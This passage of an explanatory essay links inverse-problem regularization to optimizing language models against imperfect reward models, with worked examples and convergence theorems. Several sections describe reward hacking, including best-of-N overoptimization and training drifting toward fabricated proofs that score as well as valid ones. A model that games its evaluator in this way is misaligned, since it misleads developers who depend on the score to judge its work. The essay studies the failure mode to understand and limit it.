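# What inverse-problem regularization teaches about optimizing against learned evaluators

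## Reconstruction from noisy data and optimization of an imperfect score

An inverse problem is the task of inferring an unknown cause from indirect and noisy measurements of its effects. Computed tomography (CT) is the textbook example. A scanner passes X-rays through a patient and records how much of each ray gets through, and a computer then searches for the cross-section of the body that would produce those readings. Taking readings from fewer angles exposes the patient to less harmful radiation, but it also means that many cross-sections fit the readings. Some of the closest fits are full of streaks and speckle because they reproduce the detector's noise along with its signal. The standard remedy is regularization, which uses a penalty, a constraint or other outside knowledge to keep errors in the data from dominating the answer.

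Machine learning has a similar problem. Developers often tune a language model (a network that generates text) to raise the scores that a second network, the reward model, gives its answers. The reward model is trained on a limited number of human judgments, and it scores some answers incorrectly. Light tuning usually improves the text, but heavy tuning can push the language model toward whatever the reward model scores too highly, such as padding, flattery or an authoritative tone.

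Reconstruction from noisy data and optimization of an imperfect score both search over candidates using a quantity that contains errors, and the search can end up fitting those errors. No single established theory covers both. Some links between them are published identities, while others are analogies, which can suggest where to look but don't prove anything on their own.

### Inverse problems

The problem is usually written as y = A(x) + n, where x is the unknown (such as the pixel values in a CT image), y is the measured data and n is the noise. The forward operator A is the physical rule that turns an object into noise-free measurements. In CT it is the Radon transform, which adds up the image's values along each line a ray could take. Computing A(x) is routine, but recovering x from y is hard.

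In 1902 the mathematician Jacques Hadamard laid down three conditions for a well-posed problem: a solution exists, there is only one, and it changes continuously with the data. A problem that fails any of them is ill-posed. Schönlieb and Shumaylov (2025), in *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems*, show with small systems of linear equations how each condition can fail. If there are more measurements than unknowns, noise can push y to a point that no x reaches, and then no exact solution exists. If there are fewer measurements than unknowns, infinitely many solutions may fit. If the numbers match, A may have an inverse that is useless in practice, because applying it to noisy data gives

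A⁻¹y = x + A⁻¹n

and the noise term can swamp x. Suppose A shrinks some fine-grained pattern a thousandfold. Then A⁻¹ enlarges the noise in that pattern a thousandfold. Blurring behaves like this, since it nearly erases fine detail, and so, more mildly, does the Radon transform. It damps a wave pattern by the inverse square root of the pattern's frequency, with no floor, so there is no ceiling on how much its inverse amplifies noise.

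The solution is not unique because of the null space, the set of changes to x that leave the measurements unchanged. If a device reports only the sum of two pixels, and that sum is 10, then (5, 5), (10, 0) and (−90, 100) all fit perfectly, because adding an amount to one pixel and subtracting it from the other does not change the reading. Choosing between them requires another kind of measurement or outside knowledge about the pixels, and reducing the detector's noise would not help.

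A regularizer R(x) supplies that knowledge as a cost on implausible solutions. The reconstruction is then the x that minimizes

‖A(x) − y‖² + α R(x)

where the first term measures the misfit to the data and α is the penalty strength. Tikhonov regularization uses the squared size of x, or its squared distance from a reference, and with a very small α it picks out (5, 5) in the two-pixel example. For images the squared penalty often falls on the gradient, the differences between neighboring pixels. Total-variation regularization charges for the absolute differences instead of their squares, and the change matters at edges. A jump of height 1 between two neighboring pixels costs 1 under either rule. If the same rise takes ten equal steps, the total-variation cost is still 1 while the squared cost drops to 0.1. The squared penalty therefore favors smearing the edge, and total variation is indifferent.

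There is also a probabilistic way to read the penalty. A prior is a distribution that states how plausible each x is before any measurement. If the prior is proportional to exp(−R(x)) and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², Bayes' theorem gives the posterior, the distribution of x given the data:

p(x | y) ∝ exp(−‖A(x) − y‖² / 2σ²) × exp(−R(x))

Its most probable point is the minimizer above with α = 2σ², so noisier data require a heavier penalty. Many recent methods replace the hand-written R with a learned prior, a model trained on examples of plausible solutions. Either way, the assumed distribution differs somewhat from the real one, and the data cannot correct this difference, called the prior mismatch, in the null space.

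### Learned evaluators

A learned evaluator is a trained model that scores candidates, such as a reward model or a network that predicts how tightly a protein will bind. Its output is the proxy score, r̂(x), and the quality it was meant to measure is the true score, r(x). To fit a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers, record which answer in each pair a person prefers, and adjust r̂ so that the Bradley–Terry formula matches those choices as closely as possible. The formula gives the probability of preferring a to b as 1/(1 + exp(r̂(b) − r̂(a))). It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the probabilities.

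Optimization starts from a reference policy π₀, the distribution over outputs that the model has before tuning, and looks for a better policy π. The standard objective, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give it in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, is to maximize, for each prompt,

E_π[r̂(x)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

where E_π is the average over outputs drawn from π, and β is the penalty strength. The KL divergence is the average, again under π, of the logarithm of the density ratio π(x)/π₀(x). It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π makes common what π₀ makes rare.

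Without the penalty, the best policy produces the top-scoring output and nothing else. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this collapse would happen even if the score were perfect, so it is a different fault from exploitation. Exploitation, or reward hacking, is a rise in the proxy score that comes from the evaluator's errors rather than from an improvement in the true score. Wang and colleagues count a rise as exploitation only if the true score falls.

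Exploitation does not require training. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with an open reward model as the evaluator. As N grew, accuracy rose and then declined, while the proxy score of the chosen answers stayed high.

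### The score as evidence

The better-established link between the two fields treats the reference policy as a prior and the score as evidence. Korbak and colleagues show that the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective is

π_opt(x) = π₀(x) exp(r̂(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats it with β kept explicit. Put both terms of the objective under one average, and they become −β times the average of log[π(x) / (π₀(x) exp(r̂(x)/β))]. Substituting Z π_opt(x) for the denominator turns the whole objective into

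β log Z − β KL(π‖π_opt)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π_opt.

In inverse problems the posterior has the same form. *The Bayesian Approach To Inverse Problems* (2013) writes it as the normalized product of the prior and exp(−Φ), where Φ measures the misfit to the data. Setting Φ equal to −r̂/β turns one formula into the other. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025), a tutorial on image and protein generators, puts inverse problems and alignment under a single objective. It notes that the reward is usually a known likelihood in inverse problems and usually a learned regressor in alignment. Diffusion models generate an image by removing noise step by step, and Wang and Bouman (2026) similarly state in *When the Prior Is Wrong* that steering such a model with a reward can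 count as solving an inverse problem in which the reward is the likelihood.

An output with zero probability under the reference policy still has zero probability after optimization, however high its score, just as a posterior gives zero probability to anything the prior rules out. This is weak protection for language models, because they typically give almost any string some small probability. β acts as a noise variance, so a large β amounts to treating the score as a noisy measurement.

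The likelihood here has a weaker basis than in CT, where it comes from the statistics of a real detector. To get a likelihood from a reward, Korbak and colleagues introduce a yes-or-no variable meaning "this output is optimal" and define its probability as exp(r̂(x)), for scores that never exceed zero. This definition is reasonable when the score is the log-probability from a well-calibrated classifier. For a typical reward model it is a convention, and nobody has measured the corresponding noise variance. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view so far gives little guidance on choosing such settings. It also doesn't explain why the average score rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence, a pattern others had seen in training.

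The posterior formula also depends on the choice of KL divergence. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) stress in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* that there is often no canonical way to measure how far a new distribution has moved from the old one. They take a reference distribution with two equal humps, centered at −2 and 2, and a reward that peaks at 2. A KL penalty reweights the humps, so that the left one's share of the probability drops from half to about 11%. A Wasserstein penalty, which grows with the distance that probability moves, shifts the points instead, so that the left hump moves to 0. Only the reweighted distribution is a Bayesian posterior of the kind described above.

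The total-variation distance, another measure of closeness, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. Despite the shared name, it is unrelated to total-variation regularization, which penalizes jumps within a single image.

### Evaluator error as measurement noise

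The other way to connect the fields is through their errors. If we write the proxy score as the true score plus an error, r̂(x) = r(x) + e(x), then e seems to play the role of the noise n in y = A(x) + n. A careless reconstruction reproduces the noise, much as a careless search finds outputs with large positive e. This is an analogy, and the first question is whether optimization amplifies errors as inversion does.

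If the error is small everywhere, it does not. Suppose the proxy is never off by more than ε. Let x̂ be the output with the highest proxy score and x′ the output with the highest true score. Then

r(x̂) ≥ r̂(x̂) − ε ≥ r̂(x′) − ε ≥ r(x′) − 2ε

so choosing by the proxy costs at most 2ε. The argument works equally well for policies and average scores. *COBALT* (2026), on training models to revise computer code over several turns, uses it to bound the cost of optimizing a simpler stand-in objective. Nothing here corresponds to the thousandfold amplification of the bad inverse. What can jump is the identity of the winner. If two very different outputs have nearly equal scores, a tiny error decides which one comes out on top, and Hadamard's continuity condition fails for the output although the loss in true score stays small.

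Developers usually can't guarantee ε, the bound on the evaluator's worst-case error. They fit and test an evaluator on samples, often from the reference policy, so they can at best control its average error. Huang and colleagues therefore define evaluator quality as the mean squared error over outputs drawn from that policy. If the reference policy produces an output once in a million draws and the evaluator overrates it by a full point, that output adds only one millionth to the mean squared error. With no other flaws, the evaluator would have a root-mean-square error of 0.001, and using that figure as ε would suggest a loss of at most 0.002. But the worst-case error is 1, and a strong enough search will find the overrated output. Density ratios matter because the loss that no algorithm can rule out grows with the ratio between the policy one hopes to match and the reference policy.

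*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, which have reference probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and true scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy is 60% true score and 40% a spurious component that favors the rare, poor output. If that component is 1 for the rare output and 0 for the other two, the proxy scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Under the reference policy, the proxy and the true score are positively correlated, and the proxy ranks the two common outputs correctly. The posterior formula gives the following averages.

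| Penalty strength β | Probability of the rare output | Average proxy score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

With β at 0.1, optimization improves the policy, even though the rare output is already four times as common. At 0.02, the policy is much worse than the initial policy. The proxy score keeps rising as β falls, so it doesn't show when further optimization starts to make the policy worse.

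In this formula, an error of ε in the score is an error of ε/β in the log-likelihood, so a weaker penalty magnifies the error. If the error never exceeds ε, the probability of any output under the optimized policy shifts by a factor of at most exp(2ε/β). For ε = 0.05, that factor is about 2.7 when β is 0.1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.01. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) similarly studies how far the posterior in a reconstruction problem moves when the log-likelihood or the prior is slightly wrong.

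### Correspondences and differences

| Reconstruction | Optimization against an evaluator | Standing of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Reference policy | Published by Korbak and colleagues |
| Log-likelihood of the data | Proxy score divided by β | Published; Wang and Bouman state it for diffusion models |
| Posterior | KL-penalized optimum | Published, with proof |
| Noise variance | Penalty strength β | Follows from comparing the formulas |
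| Null space | Outputs with equal proxy scores | Analogy |
| Measurement noise | Evaluator error | Analogy |

The comparison in the null-space row is closer than one might expect. Wang and colleagues describe evaluators as lossy compressors that give the same score to quite different behavior, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may be rated equally. Under the posterior formula, two outputs with equal scores keep the probability ratio they had under the reference policy. If the model produced fabricated proofs three times as often as valid ones before, it still does. Likewise, in a CT image, the prior alone determines whatever the measurements don't. But the formula describes the exact optimum, and training only approximates it. Wang and colleagues argue that training drifts toward the behavior that earns the score most easily, which would favor the fabrication.

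The prior and the reference policy enter the algebra in the same way but serve different purposes. A prior over CT images is meant to describe real patients, presumably including the one being scanned. A reference policy describes a model's outputs before tuning, which tuning is meant to improve. The best answer to a hard question may be one that the reference policy almost never produces. A penalty strong enough to keep the search away from the evaluator's mistakes may then also keep it away from the best answers.

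A patient also has one actual cross-section, whether or not anyone can recover it. Some true scores are equally definite, such as whether a program passes its tests. Helpfulness is less definite. Korbak and colleagues collect agreement rates from three projects that trained language models on human feedback. In one, annotators agreed with one another 68% of the time and with the researchers 77% of the time. In the second, annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time, and in the third, they agreed with the researchers 63%. Part of what looks like evaluator error may therefore be disagreement about what the evaluator should have learned.

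The most important practical difference is that a reconstruction can be checked against data. If the typical size of the noise in a scan is known, a candidate image should reproduce the readings to about that accuracy. An image that matches them much more closely is fitting noise, and the operator can detect this without seeing the true cross-section. A proxy score can't be checked this way because it has no target value. In the three-output example, an average of 0.63 just looks better than 0.53, and since the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary, no particular value can be identified as suspiciously high. Detecting when further optimization starts to lower the true score requires some separate measurement of the true score.

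## Theorems on Tikhonov and total-variation regularization

For a linear forward operator, we can calculate exactly how a quadratic penalty changes a reconstruction. The calculation treats each pattern in the unknown separately, and it explains most of what the convergence theorems later guarantee.

### The singular-value filter

The unknown is a sum of perpendicular patterns. The matrix A maps each one to its own pattern in the data and multiplies its strength by a number s ≥ 0, called the singular value. For a typical blur, the patterns are waves, with s close to 1 for slow waves and close to 0 for rapid ones. A pattern with s = 0 lies in the null space. If x is the strength of one pattern in the unknown and y is the strength of the matching pattern in the data, then y = s·x without noise, so the reconstruction splits into separate problems with one unknown each.

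For each pattern, Tikhonov regularization minimizes

(s·x − y)² + α x²

Setting the derivative to zero gives s(s·x − y) + αx = 0, and therefore

x = s·y / (s² + α)

Without the penalty, the answer would be y/s. The penalty multiplies it by s²/(s² + α), which is close to 1 when s² is far above α and close to 0 when s² is far below it. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (Melnyk and Neumayer, 2026) treats this factor as one of a family of filters that also includes truncation and the Landweber method. Truncation drops every pattern with s² below α and leaves the others unchanged. The Landweber method improves the fit step by step and stops early, with more steps corresponding to a smaller α.

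Take two patterns with singular values 1 and 0.1, so that A = diag(1, 0.1), and let the truth be (1, 1). The exact data are (1, 0.1). Suppose the second reading is off by +0.2 or −0.2, with equal chances. Substituting y = s·x + n into the formula splits the error of each component into two parts:

bias = −α·x / (s² + α), amplified noise = s·n / (s² + α)

The noise is as often positive as negative, so the squares of the two parts add up to the mean squared error.

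| α | First component | Size of bias, second component | Size of noise, second component | Root-mean-square error, second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

The error is smallest at α = 0.04, which is the noise variance divided by the square of the true component. Computing that ratio requires knowing the true component. Ignoring the second reading and answering 0 would give an error of 1, and the best penalty reduces that only to 0.89, because the noise in the reading is twice as large as the signal. The penalty does prevent an error much larger than 1. Raising α to 1 spoils the estimate of the first component as well, although its reading was perfect.

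The same formula limits how much noise is amplified, because the factor s/(s² + α) is largest at s = √α, where it equals 1/(2√α). If A shrinks a pattern a thousandfold, setting α = 0.0001 lowers the noise multiplier from 1,000 to about 10 but preserves only 1% of the pattern's true strength.

### Convergence and its speed

Suppose the total noise has norm at most δ. Adding the two parts over all patterns gives

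error ≤ δ/(2√α) + size of the bias

Melnyk and Neumayer call the first term the data error and the second the approximation error. As α goes to zero, the approximation error disappears but the bound on the data error grows without limit. By the convergence theorem, the reconstruction converges to x†, the exact solution with the smallest norm, if α goes to zero as δ does, but slowly enough that δ²/α also goes to zero. This holds even for the worst noise of size at most δ. The choice α = δ satisfies the condition, but α = δ² does not, and the bound on the data error then stays at 1/2 however small δ becomes.

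The theorem gives no speed. *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020) proves that no single error bound that shrinks with δ can cover every truth when the inverse is discontinuous, and convergence may be arbitrarily slow. The trouble comes from truths that consist largely of patterns with tiny singular values. A source condition rules them out by assuming that each component of the truth has the form

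x = s^ν · w

where the numbers w have a total norm of at most ρ. The truth must then be weak wherever the instrument is weak, and increasingly so for larger ν. If A integrates a function, for example, the condition with ν = 2 amounts to a second derivative of norm at most ρ, together with suitable values at the ends.

With this assumption and a suitable α, the worst-case error is at most a constant times

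δ^(ν/(ν+1)) · ρ^(1/(ν+1))

For ν = 1, that is √(δρ), and for ν = 2, it is δ^(2/3)ρ^(1/3). Reducing the noise a thousandfold reduces the error bound about 32-fold in the first case and 100-fold in the second. Tikhonov regularization cannot do better than the second rate, however smooth the true solution is. Its filter slightly shrinks even the strong patterns, which adds a bias roughly proportional to α, and balancing that bias against the noise term δ/√α gives δ^(2/3). Truncation leaves the strong patterns unchanged, so its rate has no such limit.

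Every method needs some assumption about the truth. Suppose a truth x satisfies the source condition and A shrinks it to below the noise level. A reading of exactly zero is then compatible with both x and −x, and any single answer is wrong by at least the norm of x for one of them. Melnyk and Neumayer use a similar argument to show that the rates above are the best possible for their classes of truths. *Optimal Convergence Rates Results for Linear Inverse Problems in Hilbert Spaces* (2015) shows that a related assumption, the variational source condition, is equivalent to the corresponding rate, so if a reconstruction converges at that rate, the truth must satisfy the condition.

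The two-component example also shows that a convergence rate may give little information about the error for one particular measurement. With finitely many nonzero singular values, every truth without a null-space part satisfies a source condition for some ρ. For the truth (1, 1) and ν = 1, w is (1, 10), so ρ is about 10. With δ = 0.2, √(δρ) is 1.42 before multiplying by any constant, which is about the same as the error of 1.41 from answering (0, 0) without looking at the data.

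*Regularization of Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2025) describes choosing α from such theorems as mainly of theoretical interest, because it requires a noise bound and the smoothness of the true solution, and practitioners usually know neither. A source condition is an assumption about the true solution that the data can't confirm, because it concerns exactly the patterns that the noise hides.

### The reference and the null space

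When the penalty measures the distance from a reference x⁰, an initial guess, the objective for a possibly nonlinear forward operator F is

‖F(x) − y‖² + α‖x − x⁰‖²

*Regularization of Nonlinear Inverse Problems* proves convergence here by comparing the minimizer, x_α, with an exact solution x† that lies as close to x⁰ as any exact solution does. The exact solution misses the noisy data by at most δ. Since x_α has the lowest total cost,

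α‖x_α − x⁰‖² ≤ δ² + α‖x† − x⁰‖²

Dividing by α gives

‖x_α − x⁰‖² ≤ δ²/α + ‖x† − x⁰‖²

If δ²/α goes to zero, the limit is no farther from x⁰ than x† is. The misfit also goes to zero, so the limit is an exact solution, and therefore one of those nearest to x⁰. The proof requires that an exact solution exists and that F has a mild closedness property, which ensures that F maps the limit of a sequence of candidates to the limit of their data.

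The reconstruction therefore converges to the solution nearest the reference, which may not be the truth. In the linear case, the misfit doesn't depend on the null-space component of x, so the penalty alone sets that component to its reference value for every α above zero, however small. For example, if the device that reports the sum of two pixels gives a perfect reading of 10 and the reference is (2, 6), the reconstruction goes to (3, 7) as α goes to zero. This adds equal amounts to both pixels and keeps their difference at −4. If the truth is (9, 1), the error remains however precise the device becomes.

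With a nonlinear operator, a small change in the reference can move the minimizer a long way. Let F(x) = x² and y = 1. The limit is 1 if the reference is 0.1 and −1 if it is −0.1. If the reference is exactly 0, then 1 and −1 are equally near. A minimizer exists in each case, but because it can jump like this, the stability theorem for nonlinear operators guarantees only that, as the data converge, some subsequence of the minimizers converges to a minimizer for the limiting data.

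A rate requires more. With α proportional to δ, the error shrinks like √δ provided that F is nearly linear around the truth, with a curvature constant L, and that

x† − x⁰ = F′(x†)*ω, with L‖ω‖ < 1

Here F′(x†) is the linear approximation of F at the truth, and the asterisk denotes its adjoint (for a matrix, the transpose). The measurements must be sensitive to the difference between the truth and the reference, and the more curved F is, the smaller this difference must be. If F is linear, L is zero and the size restriction disappears.

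*Regularization of Nonlinear Inverse Problems* gives an example where the unknown is the coefficient x(t) in the equation −y″ + x·y = 16 on the unit interval. The exact data are y = 8t(1 − t), and the only solution is x = 0. Some slightly altered data also have exactly one solution each, and these solutions grow without bound as the alterations shrink to zero. The source condition holds if the reference, which is the initial guess, is a smooth bump that is low enough and vanishes near both ends, so a good guess is one of the theorem's assumptions.

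Other penalties can replace the squared distance. Schönlieb and Shumaylov state that, in finite dimensions, regularized solutions exist, are unique and stable, and converge for any strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upward at least as fast as some multiple of the squared norm. They converge to the exact solution with the smallest penalty. Total variation is not strongly convex, and its minimizer need not be unique. If a device measures only the difference between two pixels, adding the same amount to both changes neither the measurement nor the total variation, so infinitely many images tie for the minimum.

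### Total variation

Rudin, Osher and Fatemi proposed total variation for removing noise from images in 1992. As the pixels shrink toward zero size, a squared-gradient penalty rules out sharp edges in the reconstruction, but total variation still allows them. If a function rises by 1 over a width w, the integral of its squared derivative is at least 1/w. A sharp edge has w = 0, so its squared-gradient penalty is infinite, while its total variation is still 1.

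In two dimensions, total variation has a geometric form. A region of height h above a flat background costs h times its perimeter, and the cost of a general image is the sum of the perimeters of all its level sets, the regions brighter than each given value. This is why the penalty removes speckle and spares objects. Suppose the task is pure denoising, with A the identity, and a region with area a and perimeter P keeps its shape while its height drops from h to h′. The cost is then

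a(h − h′)² + αP·h′

and the minimum is at h′ = h − αP/(2a), or at zero if that is negative. Counting the perimeter in pixel sides, with α = 0.5 and a wide background, three regions of height 1 come out as follows:

| Region | Perimeter | Area | Height after denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Square, 5 × 5 | 20 | 25 | 0.80 |
| Square, 100 × 100 | 400 | 10,000 | 0.99 |

The isolated pixel vanishes, while the large square keeps almost all its height and its edges stay in place. The calculation also shows the penalty's first known fault, loss of contrast. Every region loses some height, and small regions lose the most. A 5 × 5 spot only 0.2 brighter than its surroundings would disappear, whether it was noise or a small tumor.

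The second fault is staircasing, which turns smooth slopes into flat steps. Suppose the truth is the ramp 0, 1, 2, 3, and noise changes it to 0, 2, 1, 3. With α = 0.5, the total-variation reconstruction is 0.25, 1.5, 1.5, 2.75. The penalty lowers the false peak and raises the false dip until they meet. It doesn't restore the slope between them, because the penalty on a sequence that never falls depends only on its first and last values, and so is the same for an even slope as for a plateau between two jumps. The squared error falls from 2 to about 0.6, but the reconstruction has an edge on either side of the plateau, where the truth has a uniform slope.

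Burger, Korolev and Rasch (2018), in *Convergence rates and structure of solutions of inverse problems*, found that the kind of error total variation produces depends on how the data constrain the solution. They required the solution to fit the data within known error bounds instead of penalizing its squared misfit. In their deblurring experiments, total variation alone then missed some jumps and gave overly smooth results, the reverse of staircasing. When the true solution was piecewise constant, adding a small penalty on the summed absolute values restored its flat regions. They also adapted a second, debiasing step that reduces the loss of contrast.

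Total variation can fill a null space well when its assumption holds. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) measures an image's Fourier coefficients, the strengths of its component waves, and measuring only some of them shortens the scan. The unmeasured coefficients are the null space. Tikhonov regularization with a zero reference sets them to zero, while total variation sets them to values that keep the gradient sparse, so that most neighboring pixels are equal. Schönlieb and Shumaylov note that if the true gradient is sparse, total variation can give a near-perfect image from heavily undersampled data. Both methods' images fit the measurements, and the total-variation image is better only because its assumption about the object is right.

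The error bounds for total variation use a different yardstick. The Bregman distance is the gap, at the reconstruction, between the penalty and a tangent to it at the truth:

D(x, x†) = R(x) − R(x†) − ⟨ξ, x − x†⟩

where ξ is the slope of the tangent. For R(x) = ‖x‖² it equals the ordinary squared distance. *Convergence of Heuristic Parameter Choice Rules for Convex Tikhonov Regularisation* (2019) gives the standard source condition for convex penalties, ξ = A*w for some w. In physical terms, the data must be able to balance the pull of the penalty at the truth with a finite force. For noise-free data, the Bregman distance is then at most proportional to α, and so is the misfit.

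This guarantee is weaker than it looks because the distance does not measure loss of contrast, the penalty's best-known fault. Doubling an image's contrast doubles its total variation, and for penalties that scale this way, ⟨ξ, x†⟩ equals R(x†). Substituting x = x†/2 into the distance makes the terms cancel, so an image with half the correct contrast is at distance zero from the truth. The bound on the misfit still limits this error where the instrument measures contrast well.

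### Entropy penalties

Entropy penalties are the classical relatives of the KL divergence. For a non-negative unknown, such as a brightness or a probability, and a positive reference x⁰, the penalty is the sum over components of

x·log(x/x⁰) − x + x⁰

If x and x⁰ both sum to 1, the last two terms cancel and the penalty equals KL(x‖x⁰). The same expression is often used in the objective's data-misfit term instead. *Variational regularisation for inverse problems with imperfect forward operators* (Bungert, Burger and colleagues, 2020) lists it as a measure of misfit for Poisson noise, the random scatter in photon counts.

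Corrections to the reference are additive under squared distance and multiplicative under entropy. When the two pixels must sum to 10 and the reference is (2, 6), the nearest solution by squared distance is (3, 7), which adds 1 to each pixel. The nearest by entropy is (2.5, 7.5), which multiplies each pixel by 1.25. If a reference pixel approaches zero, so does the corresponding pixel in the entropy solution, whereas squared distance would still add to it.

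The Kullback–Leibler expression is a Bregman distance generated by the function x·log x. *On Tikhonov functionals penalized by Bregman distances* (2020) obtains error estimates for linear problems from the same kind of source condition, ξ = A*w. For entropy, the slope ξ is log(x†/x⁰), where x† is the truth and x⁰ is the reference. The condition thus restricts the ratio of truth to reference, and it fails if any component of the truth is zero where the reference is positive, since the logarithm is then infinite. The error estimates for squared distance and KL therefore use an assumption of the same form, although the two penalties determine the solution's null-space component differently.

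### Errors in the forward operator

All the results so far assume that the reconstruction uses the right A. In practice it uses an approximation Ã, because a microscope's blur is known only roughly or a simulation has limited resolution. Suppose the two never differ by more than h on inputs of norm 1. Then

‖Ãx − Ax‖ ≤ h‖x‖

and the error grows with the solution. For an operator of norm 1 that is accurate to within 0.01 and an image of norm 1,000, the mismatch can reach 10. If the detector noise has norm 1, the model may contribute ten times as much error as the detector. Repeating the scan would average out the noise and leave the mismatch unchanged.

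The comparison argument for convergence still works with the new error. The readings that Ã predicts for the true solution x† differ from the noisy data by at most δ + h‖x†‖. Convergence therefore requires both h and δ to go to zero, and α to go to zero more slowly than (δ + h)². If h stays fixed, the reconstruction may approach the wrong answer. Suppose a singular value is 0.12 but the software uses 0.1. A true component of 1 then gives an exact reading of 0.12, and the reconstruction goes to 1.2 as α goes to zero.

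A penalty does not reliably fix this. With α = 0.002 the filter happens to return 1, but if the true singular value were 0.08, plain inversion would give 0.8 and the same penalty would lower it to 0.67. Tikhonov regularization pulls the estimate toward its reference whichever way the operator is wrong. *Diagnosing Forward Operator Error Using Optimal Transport* (2018) makes the stronger claim that even a modest operator error will probably ruin a reconstruction whatever the penalty. The bound supports a narrower claim, that the damage depends on h‖x‖ and on how strongly the regularized inverse amplifies it. A modest error in a well-measured pattern, like the one above, therefore causes only modest damage.

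Allowing for the operator error can also change the kind of problem to be solved. Burger and colleagues describe the natural approach, which looks for the solution with the smallest penalty among all x that satisfy

‖Ãx − y‖ ≤ δ + h‖x‖

The allowed misfit grows with the size of the solution, and the set of acceptable solutions may split into separate pieces. With a single unknown x, Ã = 0.1, h = 0.2, y = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, every x above about 0.67 or below −2 is acceptable, but nothing in between is. The true multiplier could lie anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3, so the data don't determine the sign of x. The set is not convex, and a search that starts in one piece may never find the other.

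Knowing more about the error avoids the problem. Burger and colleagues assume lower and upper operators, Aˡ and Aᵘ, that bracket the true one for every non-negative x. If the exact data lie between yˡ and yᵘ, the acceptable solutions are those with

Aˡx ≤ yᵘ and Aᵘx ≥ yˡ

These conditions are linear, so the set is convex again. For instance, if the multiplier lies between 0.08 and 0.12 and the exact reading between 0.09 and 0.11, x lies between 0.75 and about 1.38. Under a source condition and some technical assumptions, Burger and colleagues prove that the Bregman distance to the truth shrinks in proportion to the widths of these intervals, the same rate as with an exact operator. Bungert and colleagues extend the method to other measures of misfit. They also report an earlier finding that a rule based only on the norm bound h produced too strong a penalty, because it adds up worst cases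 that do not occur together.

A norm bound may hold only over a limited region. For one nonlinear problem, *Regularization of Nonlinear Inverse Problems* gives an error of (1 + ‖x‖) times a term that shrinks with the square of the grid resolution. Because of the factor (1 + ‖x‖), refining the grid makes the simulation uniformly accurate only over solutions of limited size. An unrestricted search can still reach an x for which a given grid is too coarse.

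### What an evaluator would have to satisfy

The convergence theorems concern an equation F(x) = y where y is known. A designer who wants a molecule with a specified binding strength has such an equation, with the evaluator approximating F, but a developer who wants the highest possible score has no target value y. Even with a target, the theorem requires that some output attain it and that a single bound on the evaluator's error hold for every output the search can reach. As the evaluator improves, if the penalty weakens more slowly than the square of the error bound, the optimized outputs converge to the output nearest the reference among those that meet the target. That output will be good in the respects the evaluator doesn't measure only if the reference already is.

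At a fixed penalty strength, the penalized objective needs suitable curvature for its optimum to be unique and stable. When optimizing a policy over a finite list of outputs, the average score is linear in the probabilities and the KL divergence is strictly convex, so there is one optimum and it changes continuously with the scores. When searching for a single image or design, a neural network's score may have many peaks, and a squared-distance penalty guarantees a unique best output only if the penalty's curvature outweighs the network's everywhere.

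A convergence rate would require a source condition, meaning that the best output differs from the reference mainly in ways that strongly affect the evaluator's score. An excellent answer whose merits barely change the score violates this condition, and the violation can't be detected from the score. The theorems on total variation require a quantity with neighboring points and gradients, such as an image or a physical design, and their benefit depends on the right answer having large flat regions. They don't directly apply to a probability distribution over unrelated sentences.

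Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement-learning-based Algorithms for Optimization Problems and Applications to Inverse Problems*, connect reinforcement learning, which adjusts a search rule to earn more reward, with Tikhonov regularization. Their reward for an inverse problem is the negative of the sum of the misfit and the penalty. They compute it with a known forward map, so it contains no error from a learned evaluator. They also penalize the squared parameters of the search rule. This differs from the KL penalty used for language models, which restricts the distribution of outputs, because two very different sets of parameters can produce the same distribution.

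The bound on operator error suggests the most usable condition. Suppose the evaluator's error changes by at most h per unit of distance from the reference x⁰, and the search maximizes r̂(x) − α‖x − x⁰‖². At the optimum x̂, at distance d from the reference, the penalized score is at least as high as at x⁰ itself. Hence

r(x̂) ≥ r(x⁰) + αd² − hd ≥ r(x⁰) − h²/(4α)

The evaluator's error can raise the score by at most hd, while the penalty subtracts αd², so the error alone can't offset the penalty for a move longer than h/α. With h = 0.2 and α = 0.1, the true score can't fall more than 0.1 below that of the reference. The inequality follows from the two assumptions alone, without a source condition or a target score. But the bound h must hold at every output the search can reach, and a low average error on test samples doesn't establish that.

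## Theorems on learned priors

Tikhonov and total-variation penalties encode a person's guess about the solution, for example that it is small or mostly flat. A learned prior takes its assumptions from examples. A hospital with thousands of good brain scans can train a network on them and use it to favor reconstructions that look like brains. The network may generate the candidates, supply the penalty, clean up the image at each step of the search, or help sample the posterior. Mathematicians have proved guarantees for each use, and each guarantee depends on how the network behaves over a whole set of images, most of which it never saw in training.

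### Searching a generator's outputs

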